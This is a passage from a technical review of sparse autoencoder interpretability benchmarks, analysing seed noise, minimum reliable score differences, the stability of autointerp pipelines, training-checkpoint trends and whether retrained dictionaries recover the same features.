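| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |

Results for the other three SAEs were similar. Variation was below 1% for disentanglement, autointerp and both kinds of probing, and higher for SCR and TPP. Outside TPP's small settings, the largest variation was 27%, for SCR top-500 on GPT-2 small.

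TPP top-10 has a coefficient of variation of 39%, mostly because its mean is close to zero. At top-500 the standard deviation is the same, 0.010, but the mean is 0.345, so the coefficient of variation drops to 2.8%. The standard deviation is highest between these two settings, at 0.021 for top-50 and 0.022 for top-100.

The coefficient of variation makes scores that can't get near zero look more reliable than they are. An autointerp judge that always answers "no" can be right about 71% of the time, so only about 0.125 of this SAE's 0.839 is above what a judge could get without reading a description. The standard deviation of 0.004 is 0.5% of the full score but about 3% of that 0.125, which is not much better than SCR top-10. The standard deviation is more useful for comparing two SAEs, as long as one compares it with how much SAEs' scores actually differ.

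RAVEL's disentanglement score is also less steady than it looks. It is the average of cause and isolation, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Chanin measured 0.001, which is only possible if one component rises by almost as much as the other falls. Presumably the mask selects more latents to copy under some seeds, which changes the targeted fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts. A researcher who cares about how often an edit succeeds should therefore look at the noise in cause rather than in the average.

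Chanin also reran autointerp with the same 1,000 latents each time. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on the larger Gemma SAE but stayed at 0.003 on the smaller one. So the choice of latents is only one source of the noise, and Chanin attributes the rest to the language-model judge.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher scores SAE A and SAE B once each and B scores higher. If the noise in each score is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, two SAEs with equal true scores would differ by more than $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2} \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ in 5% of comparisons.

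Chanin had only an estimate $s$ of the noise, from five runs. To allow for that, he replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of Student's t-distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. This gives the minimum reliable difference between two single-seed scores:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sae-probes at $k = 5$, the smallest meaningful gap between two SAEs is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008, so a researcher who finds a gap of 0.005 has no good reason to prefer either. For SCR top-500, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086, more than ten times as large.

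The following comparison applies these thresholds to the two Gemma SAEs, treating each of Chanin's averages as if it were the result of one run.

| Score | 65,000 latents | 16,000 latents | Gap | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
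| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.055 | 0.039 |

The gap on sae-probes is below the threshold for a reliable difference, although sae-probes is one of the least noisy scores. SCR top-10 is much noisier, but its gap is over three times the threshold. Among the gaps that pass the threshold, the larger SAE scores better on autointerp, while the smaller one scores better on SCR top-10 and TPP top-500, so a reliable difference in one score doesn't establish that one SAE is better overall.

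The threshold limits false alarms but doesn't prevent missed improvements. If B's true sae-probes score were 0.008 higher than A's, a single comparison would miss the difference about half the time. Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms. Seven types of SAE make 21 pairs, so about one pair would pass the threshold by chance even if all seven had the same true score. The threshold also doesn't account for random variation in training, which can make one SAE score higher than another of identical design.

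Running more seeds helps. If a researcher averages $S$ runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where the degrees of freedom rise to $2S - 2$ because both sets of runs now help to estimate the noise. For three and five seeds this works out as

$$S = 3:\quad 2.776 \times \sqrt{2/3}\; s = 2.776 \times 0.816\, s \approx 2.27\, s$$

$$S = 5:\quad 2.306 \times \sqrt{2/5}\; s = 2.306 \times 0.632\, s \approx 1.46\, s$$

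Chanin instead gives roughly 1.6 and 1.0, the values one gets by leaving out the $\sqrt{2}$ (2.776/√3 ≈ 1.60 and 2.306/√5 ≈ 1.03). With the $\sqrt{2}$ included, the five-seed threshold for SCR top-500 is about 0.032, not 0.022. The error does not affect his single-seed thresholds. Even with the correct figures, five seeds lower the sae-probes threshold to about 0.003, so the gap of 0.006 between the two Gemma SAEs is reliable.

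All these thresholds depend on $s$, and five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Chanin calculates that the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. He says it also varies between SAEs by up to about twofold, citing SCR top-10, but his results include much larger differences. For SCR top-500, the standard deviation was 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 small SAE. Two single-seed scores on the GPT-2 SAE would have to differ by 0.24 to be distinguished reliably, which is more than the SAE's score of 0.222. He sensibly recommends recalculating the threshold for the SAE being tested when the result matters.

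To check that his set-up matched the original, Chanin compared his averages for the smaller Gemma SAE with nine scores that Karvonen and colleagues had published for it, covering sparse probing, SCR, TPP and autointerp. Eight agreed to within 0.012, but on SCR top-500 he got 0.302 and the published score was 0.344. He describes all the gaps as well within one standard deviation, but the SCR top-500 gap of 0.042 slightly exceeds the standard deviation of 0.037, and the autointerp gap of 0.008 is more than twice its standard deviation. However, each published score presumably also comes from a single noisy run, and chance can explain all nine gaps once that noise is taken into account.

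### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A new seed doesn't change the datasets, prompts, probe settings or the language model used as a judge, which can affect scores far more than the seed does. In another experiment, Chanin ran SCR on the biographies alone, without the Amazon reviews, to save computing time. The smaller Gemma SAE's top-10 score fell from 0.287 to 0.208, a drop of almost nine times the standard deviation between seeds.

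Autointerp involves many choices of this kind, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, set out to measure their effect. They compared four ways of scoring a latent's description. As in SAEBench's autointerp test, one language model describes the latent and another, the judge, works from the description:

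- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- In detection, the judge decides which whole passages the latent fires on. The score is the AUC, which for yes-or-no answers equals the average of two accuracies, one on passages where the latent fires and one on passages where it doesn't. Chance is 0.5.
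- In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The score is again an AUC.
- In purity, the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. The score is high if the passages where the latent fires most strongly are the ones that express it.

Bills and colleagues devised the basic procedure for single neurons, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing, which need less compute than the scoring methods used at the time. SAEBench's autointerp score is a form of detection that uses accuracy instead of AUC.

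A latent may score low under any of these methods because it has no clear meaning, because its description is poor, or because the judge applied a good description badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make this complaint about explanation-based scoring in general. A high score is ambiguous too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random features can match trained ones on autointerp.

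### Changing one step at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues worked with two language models: Pythia-160M, for which they used SAEs from SAEBench, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model for which they trained their own. They aimed for about 250 latents per experiment and changed one step of the procedure at a time, using mainly a BatchTopK SAE:

- They took the text from four different collections: the Pile (the mixed web text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
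- They made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 on which a latent fired most strongly.
- They had either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini write the descriptions.
- They reworded each description three times without changing its meaning.

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout, so the results don't include any variation between judges.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

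$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC would be 1 if each latent's score were the same under every condition. An ICC near 0 means that a latent's score under one condition does not help predict its score under another. By the usual convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. In each cell below, the first value is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

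| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

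Rewording a description hardly affected the agreement between the two scorings, except in fuzzing. Changing the text collection or the sample of passages made agreement poor under every method. Agreement was poor throughout for fuzzing, but its average scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance, so there may have been few real differences between latents to detect.

A low ICC across text collections is not necessarily a fault, since a latent for assembly language should score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but point out that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

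Rankings of individual latents were just as unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten best latents under simulation or detection for each draw of example passages. On average, the lists from two draws shared fewer than one latent, about as many as random picks would share. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so ties must explain part of the low overlap. But after rewording, about nine of the top ten latents under detection stayed the same. A researcher who picks an SAE's most interpretable latents for closer study may therefore get a different set if she redraws the example passages.

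Checking that the descriptions agree doesn't reveal the problem. For latent 2208 of the Pythia SAE, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the description barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used to test the judge. Their method may also contribute, because they describe simulation as predicting the activation on each token, but in their published prompt, they ask for one number per text. If that is how the experiment ran, each correlation was calculated from only one point per text and would vary widely.

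### Steady averages, unsteady latents

Chanin's autointerp score varied by only 0.5%, which is compatible with an ICC near zero. He measured an average over 1,000 latents, whereas the ICC measures how consistent the scores of individual latents are. If two latents score 0.6 and 0.8 in one run and swap scores in the next, the average stays at 0.7 even though their ranking has reversed.

A rough calculation shows that the two results are consistent, because scores for single latents can be very noisy while the score for the whole SAE hardly changes. A latent's SAEBench score comes from only 14 judgements. If each judgement had an independent 84% chance of being right, the score of one latent would have a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16/14) ≈ 0.10. The average over 1,000 latents would have a standard deviation of 0.10/√1000 ≈ 0.003, close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured.

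Van der Ben and colleagues' own detection averages show the same pattern. Across the five draws, the average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia-160M and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus-8B.

For simulation and purity, the averages also changed between draws. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although chance should move an average over some 240 latents by only about 0.02. The draws also ranked in exactly the same order on Apertus-8B as on Pythia-160M, and the same is true of purity. Independent random draws should not do that. Each draw may have taken passages from the same positions in every latent's ranking, for example because the random seed was the same. If so, the draws differed systematically, and the simulation and purity results exaggerate the noise that truly random draws would cause. A shift shared by all latents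 also lowers the ICC, even if the latents stay in the same order.

Even for detection, the average score changes with the pipeline. On Pythia-160M it ranged from 0.655 on the Pile to 0.688 on code, and it fell to about 0.62 when the passages came from the top 100 instead of the top ten. Both shifts are at least twice 0.016, the minimum reliable difference for autointerp in Chanin's study. That threshold comes from a somewhat different version of detection, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that two papers could report reliably different scores for the same SAE just because they chose their passages differently.

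To see whether such shifts matter, van der Ben and colleagues compared them with the differences between BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs. They report that the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did, under every scoring method and on both models. The type of SAE accounted for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%. But the pipeline choices matter less for comparing whole SAEs than these shares suggest. On Pythia-160M, for example, the researchers attribute 60% of the variance in detection scores to the text collection, although the average score moved by only 0.033. Most of that 60% must come from the scores of individual latents rising and falling, changes that largely cancel out across a whole SAE.

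Their comparison of averages is more relevant. It uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The largest difference on Pythia-160M was in simulation, where the standard SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE by d = 0.44. For the same pair, the difference was 0.10 in purity and 0.01 in fuzzing, and the Matryoshka SAE was slightly ahead in detection.

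The paper describes all the differences on Apertus-8B as small, but its published averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.7 in detection, where BatchTopK scored 0.700, Matryoshka 0.619 and the standard SAE 0.618. This would be a clear win for BatchTopK, but the same BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.617 in the experiment on who writes the descriptions, which used the same text collection, describing model and judge. Some unreported difference in set-up seems to have changed its score by as much as its apparent advantage over the other two SAEs.

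## Whether the scores separate better autoencoders from worse ones

A noisy score can still be useful if good and bad sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ on it by much more than the noise. To test this, Chanin trained 16 SAEs, saved copies of each during training (checkpoints), and scored the copies with SAEBench. The scoring took 500 to 650 hours on a data-centre graphics card, at least six times as long as the training.

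### Two sets of SAEs

All 16 SAEs have 32,768 latents and take their input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Four differ a lot from one another, and the other twelve differ only a little.

The mixed set consists of two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, one of each type with $k = 50$ and one with $k = 100$. Chanin trained each SAE on 1.5 billion tokens with a single seed and saved 28 checkpoints. In his view, a benchmark has a serious problem if its scores can't separate these four SAEs.

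The Matryoshka set is closer to the comparisons that SAE designers usually make. Its four variants all have $k = 100$ and differ only in the number of inner dictionaries, $n$, which runs from 1 to 4. At each training step, Chanin drew $n$ sizes at random between 64 and 32,768 and trained inner dictionaries of those sizes along with the full one. He drew the sizes uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a size between 64 and 128 was as likely as one between 16,384 and 32,768. He trained each variant with three seeds, for 300 million tokens per run. He discarded the untrained SAE and the earliest checkpoint, which left nine checkpoints per run.

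The four Matryoshka variants may not differ in feature quality. According to Chanin, a larger $n$ covers the possible sizes more steadily but slows training. If the variants' features are equally good, even a perfect score would not separate them. Comparing these variants can therefore show that a declared winner ranked first by chance, but not whether a better score would have identified a variant with better features.

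### Signal-to-noise ratios on the mixed set

For the mixed set, Chanin computes a signal-to-noise ratio for each score from the checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores}}{\text{typical fluctuation of one SAE's score between checkpoints}}$$

To measure the fluctuation, he fits a quadratic curve to each SAE's scores over training and takes the standard deviation of the scores around that curve, so that steady improvement doesn't count as noise. Suppose four SAEs have average scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. The standard deviation of these averages is about 0.026, and if each SAE's score fluctuates by 0.01 around its curve, the ratio of the two is 2.6.

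| Score | SNR |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE), explained variance | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| Sparse probing, k = 10 | 2.8 |
| SCR, top-2 to top-20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| SCR, top-50 to top-500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, top-50 and top-100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| TPP, top-5, top-10 and top-500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| RAVEL, cause | 1.0 |
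| RAVEL, isolation | 0.7 |

A single checkpoint is more reliable for comparing two SAEs than Chanin suggests. Chanin says that picking a winner from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 2 or less. If the SAEs' average scores and the fluctuations are both normally distributed, one checkpoint puts a random pair in the right order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arctan(\text{SNR})/\pi$. This is 75% for RAVEL's cause score, 84% for autointerp and about 95% for sae-probes. The "right order" here means only the order that the same score would give if averaged over many checkpoints.

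A high ratio also doesn't mean that a score tracks quality. An SAE with 100 active latents reconstructs better than a similar one with 50, so MSE separates half of this set almost by construction. The difference in sparsity also raises the ratio for other scores that depend on L0. A low ratio does count against a score, because these four SAEs differ in both type and sparsity.

### Scores that fall during training

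On the mixed set, the scores for reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentanglement all rose during training for every SAE, as Chanin expects of a good score. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores stayed nearly flat, and SCR and TPP often fell.

He fitted a straight line to each SAE's scores after the first 100 million tokens. The slopes below are for the two SAEs with $k = 50$, in score units per billion training tokens.

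| Score and SAE | top-5 | top-10 | top-20 | top-50 | top-100 | top-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | +0.022 | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.046 | −0.066 |

During training, TPP rises for all four SAEs at settings up to top-10 and falls for all four from top-50 upward, though one already falls at top-20. SCR falls for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting and for both Matryoshka SAEs from top-50 upward. The SCR top-10 slope of −0.065 per billion tokens adds up to a loss of about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens. That is nearly three times 0.031, the minimum reliable difference Chanin found for that score on a Gemma Scope SAE. The scores also fall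 at large $N$ in the Matryoshka set.

Two of Chanin's summaries claim more than these slopes support. He writes in his introduction that TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, but at top-10, his standard setting, it improves for every SAE in the mixed set, so the case against TPP top-10 has to rest on its noise and on his tests on synthetic data. He also says that the drops at top-500 imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but he leaves the untrained checkpoint out of the analysis. The slopes start at 100 million tokens, so they show only that an SAE scores lower at 1.5 billion tokens than at 100 million.

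This helps explain why SCR and TPP passed a similar test when they were new. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two scores and used improvement during training as a sanity check. At top-50, both rose on average over 200 million tokens, whereas Chanin finds that both fall at that setting. However, SCR had reached 85% of its final value after the first 20 million tokens. Many of the checkpoint scores in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench paper likewise made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. A score that climbs steeply at first and then drifts downwards would pass a check that starts from an untrained SAE but fail Chanin's check. The 2024 experiment also used a different layer of Gemma-2-2B and a language model to filter out latents unrelated to the concept, so the difference in results may have more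 than one cause.

In the same 2024 paper, a randomly initialised ReLU SAE did relatively well on TPP without that filter, which the current SAEBench version also omits. The researchers attribute this to the SAE's L0, the average number of active latents, which was about 9,000. L0 can't explain why TPP falls in Chanin's runs, because BatchTopK training holds it at $k$.

The choice of $N$ has no firm basis. Karvonen and colleagues say they raised it until the SAEs in the 2024 experiments differed significantly, and they call the best choice an open problem. Choosing $N$ this way favours settings that separate SAEs, whether or not they separate them by quality. On Chanin's mixed set, TPP separates the SAEs better at top-50 and top-100 than at top-10, but at those two settings its score falls during training.

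### Whether a good score has to rise

A falling score counts against a benchmark only if an SAE's features keep improving as it trains. They may not, because the loss can favour the wrong features, as it did in the toy example with the "red triangle" latent. Longer training could push an SAE towards feature composition or absorption. If it did, a score for how cleanly the SAE separates concepts should fall, and the scores that kept rising would be misleading.

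The SCR top-10 results fit this explanation quite well, since the score falls for both BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to limit absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar split between Matryoshka SAEs and most other types when they enlarged the dictionary instead of training for longer. The other types' SCR fell across a range of values of $N$, the number of latents switched off, which counts against the explanation that switching off a fixed number changes a smaller fraction of a larger SAE. They suspect feature splitting or absorption instead. Chanin did not run the absorption score on his checkpoints, so his data can't show whether absorption grew while SCR fell.

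Absorption is a weaker explanation for the falls at large $N$, because Matryoshka SAEs show them too. The probes can't explain the falls either, because they use the language model's activations, which don't change while the SAE trains. Any lasting trend must therefore come from what switching off the latents removes.

Switching off those latents might remove too much as training continues. The latents hold more of the activation as the reconstruction error shrinks, so switching off 500 of them may destroy information that the other probes need. Switching them off might also remove too little, if training spreads a concept over a growing number of specialised latents. Researchers could tell which is happening by plotting the two halves of TPP separately over training. In the first case the damage to the other probes would grow, and in the second the damage to the targeted probe would shrink.

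In Chanin's tests on synthetic data, SCR ranks SAEs roughly correctly at top-10 and roughly backwards at top-500. This suggests that the fall at top-500 is a fault of the score. The fall at top-10 is more ambiguous. The score may be wrong there too, or BatchTopK SAEs may actually get worse at isolating concepts as they train.

### How much of a score comes from the design

The three training seeds in the Matryoshka set allow a comparison between differences in design and luck in training. For each score, let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the result for variant $v$, training seed $s$ and checkpoint $t$. Chanin splits the variance into three parts:

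$$V_{\text{variant}} = \operatorname{Var}_v\big(\operatorname{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \operatorname{mean}_v\, \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\operatorname{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \operatorname{mean}_{v,s}\, \operatorname{Var}_t\big(x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$V_{\text{variant}}$ measures how much the overall average score differs between the four variants, $V_{\text{seed}}$ how much the score differs between training runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ how much it changes within a run. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its share of the total.

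For SCR top-10, the choice of variant accounts for 9% of the variance in scores, the training seed for 45% and the checkpoint for 46%. A researcher who trains each variant once and compares single checkpoints is therefore seeing mostly the effects of seed and checkpoint.

Even a variant share of 0.09 can arise when the variants don't differ, because noise makes their average scores differ. To see how large the share gets by chance, Chanin simulated the experiment 5,000 times with pure noise in place of scores. The share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of the simulations, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand. He uses 0.20 as the threshold for reliable evidence that a score separates the variants.

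Seven of the 34 scores clear the bar: MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity between input and reconstruction, the fraction of latents that ever fire, sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The seven are not independent, since MSE, explained variance and cosine similarity all measure reconstruction and have nearly identical shares, of 0.39 or 0.40. Sae-probes misses the bar at $k = 2$, 10 and 16, although it is the same test on the same datasets.

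The simulation has a weakness, because it treats every checkpoint as an independent draw. Real checkpoints from one training run share that run's luck. With three runs per variant, differences between runs make the variants' averages vary by about $V_{\text{seed}}/3$ even if the designs are equally good. A standard analysis of variance on the 12 run averages allows for this. Its test statistic is

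$$F = \frac{3\,V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}}$$

which should be around 1 if the variants don't differ and has to exceed about 4.1 for significance at the 5% level. The values of $F$ below are approximate, since they come from Chanin's rounded shares.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | very large |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10 |
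| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 15 |

On this test, sae-probes still separates the variants at both settings, but RAVEL's disentanglement score no longer does. On SCR top-10, the variants differ less than expected from chance variation in training alone.

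TPP top-500 moves the other way, from one of the lowest variant shares to a clear pass. Nearly all its variance lies within training runs, and because the score falls as the SAE trains, much of that variance will be the fall itself. Chanin acknowledges that $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ includes real change during training as well as noise, which lowers the variant share of any score with a strong trend. Once this trend is set aside, TPP top-500 ranks the variants in almost the same order on every seed, with an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.87, even though the score falls during training.

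The training-seed shares also cast doubt on some of the signal-to-noise ratios. Chanin trained each SAE in the mixed set only once, so the differences between those four SAEs partly reflect the training seed. For SCR top-20 in the Matryoshka set, the seed share (0.68) is four times the checkpoint share (0.17), so the standard deviation between seeds is about twice that between checkpoints. If that also holds in the longer runs, four SAEs of identical design would have a ratio of about 2 on SCR top-20, and the actual ratio of 3.5 or more would be weaker evidence that the benchmark separates different designs. The same reasoning gives a ratio of about 1.7 for sparse probing at $k = 1$ but only 0.35 for sae-probes at $k = 1$.

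Chanin also counts how often the three seeds agree on the best variant. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and sparse probing at $k = 1$, the best variant is different on each seed. He points out that this is compatible with chance. With four variants and three seeds, random choices would all differ with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, which would give about 13 such scores. For another nine scores, the best variant is the same on every seed, compared with about two expected by chance. Most of these nine measure reconstruction, and their best variant is $n = 1$, perhaps because it devotes the least of its training to inner dictionaries. The best variant on sae-probes at $k = 5$ is $n = 2$ on every seed, so the two most dependable kinds of score give different answers about which variant to use.

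The shares are rough estimates because each variant has only three seeds, the minimum for this analysis. The Matryoshka SAEs trained for a fifth as long as those in the mixed set and may not have converged. Longer training might make the differences between variants clearer or remove them. Both sets also come from one layer of one language model.

### Disagreement between scores

If several scores measured the same quality, they would rank the same SAEs in a similar order. Chanin checks this with Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when two scores give the same order and −1 when they give opposite orders. He leaves out scores whose signal-to-noise ratio is below 1. On the mixed set, 30 scores remain, and the average $\rho$ over all pairs of them is 0.44. On the Matryoshka set, 17 scores remain, and the average is 0.08.

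An average agreement of 0.44 is not strong for four SAEs that differ so much, and the choice of scores inflates it. Explained variance is a rescaled form of MSE, so the two must rank the SAEs the same way, and several settings of one test count as separate scores.

The figure of 0.08 comes from only the first of the three training seeds. Training luck doesn't explain it, because every score was computed on the same four SAEs, and scores that measure the same quality should have ranked them similarly, whatever made them differ. Fluctuation between checkpoints is a better explanation, but how much better depends on how the SAEs were ranked, which Chanin describes in two ways. In one place he ranks them by their average over checkpoints, and in another by the final checkpoint alone, which would be much noisier.

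A single disagreement between rankings is weak evidence when only four SAEs are compared. Chanin highlights that sparse probing gives conflicting rankings at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$, with a correlation of −0.4 on the Matryoshka set. But two random orderings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower in 9 cases out of 24. The low average correlation over many pairs is better evidence of disagreement.

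Scores also conflict on whether a change improves an existing SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short extra round of training substantially raised the sparse probing and RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs but notably lowered their SCR scores. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, with gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL and unlearning.

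## Whether retraining recovers the same features

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have nearly the same benchmark scores but largely different dictionaries. A researcher who bases an argument on a single latent, such as one for flattery, therefore needs to know whether it would appear again if she retrained the SAE with another random seed.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers usually measure how alike two decoder directions are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 900 in another, and researchers have to pair the latents first. They can pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbour, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one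 pairing with the highest total similarity.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for making consistency a standard criterion, average the similarity over the one-to-one pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|\,d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}\,|}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(j)}\rVert}$$

Here $d_j$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions count as a match, although an SAE whose latents are never negative can't use them interchangeably.

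Suppose a researcher trains another SAE on the toy model with the red, triangle and wooden features, and gets the directions $p = (0.8, 0.6)$, $q = (0.6, -0.8)$ and $r = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarities with SAE A's directions are:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Triangle | 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Wooden | −0.28 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

Red and triangle both have $p$ as their nearest neighbour, so the nearest-neighbour average is (0.80 + 0.96 + 0.96)/3 ≈ 0.91. A one-to-one pairing matches triangle with $p$, so red must be matched with $q$ at 0.60, which lowers the average to 0.84.

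Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count shared features because an average can hide a mixture of perfect matches and complete failures. They match the encoders and the decoders separately, and call a feature shared if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart.

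### What chance alone produces

Unrelated dictionaries also have some similarity after matching, because each latent has thousands of possible partners. The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $m$ such values is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above zero, so the best match among $m$ random directions has a similarity of about

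$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

The similarity expected by chance is √(20.8/2304) ≈ 0.10 for 32,768 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, and √(16.1/100) ≈ 0.40 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions. An average similarity of 0.40 would therefore be far above chance for Gemma but no better than chance in the smaller case.

*PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between SAEs trained with different seeds on networks that solve physics equations. It interprets this as "different but equally valid decompositions" without comparing the figure with chance. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, 0.35 would be below chance, so the SAEs might have failed to find anything stable.

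The formula gives slightly too high a value for one-to-one matching, where no two latents can share a match, and it is unreliable in very few dimensions. Song and colleagues ran one synthetic test with 16 features in only 8 dimensions. A rough calculation for that setup gives random directions a score of about 0.6, so the 0.63 that a ReLU SAE scored against the true features is hardly better than chance.

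Random directions are also a weak baseline. A language model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the features of any two SAEs trained on them will be concentrated in the same regions of the space. Their dictionaries can therefore be more similar than random ones without sharing specific features.

### How many features come back

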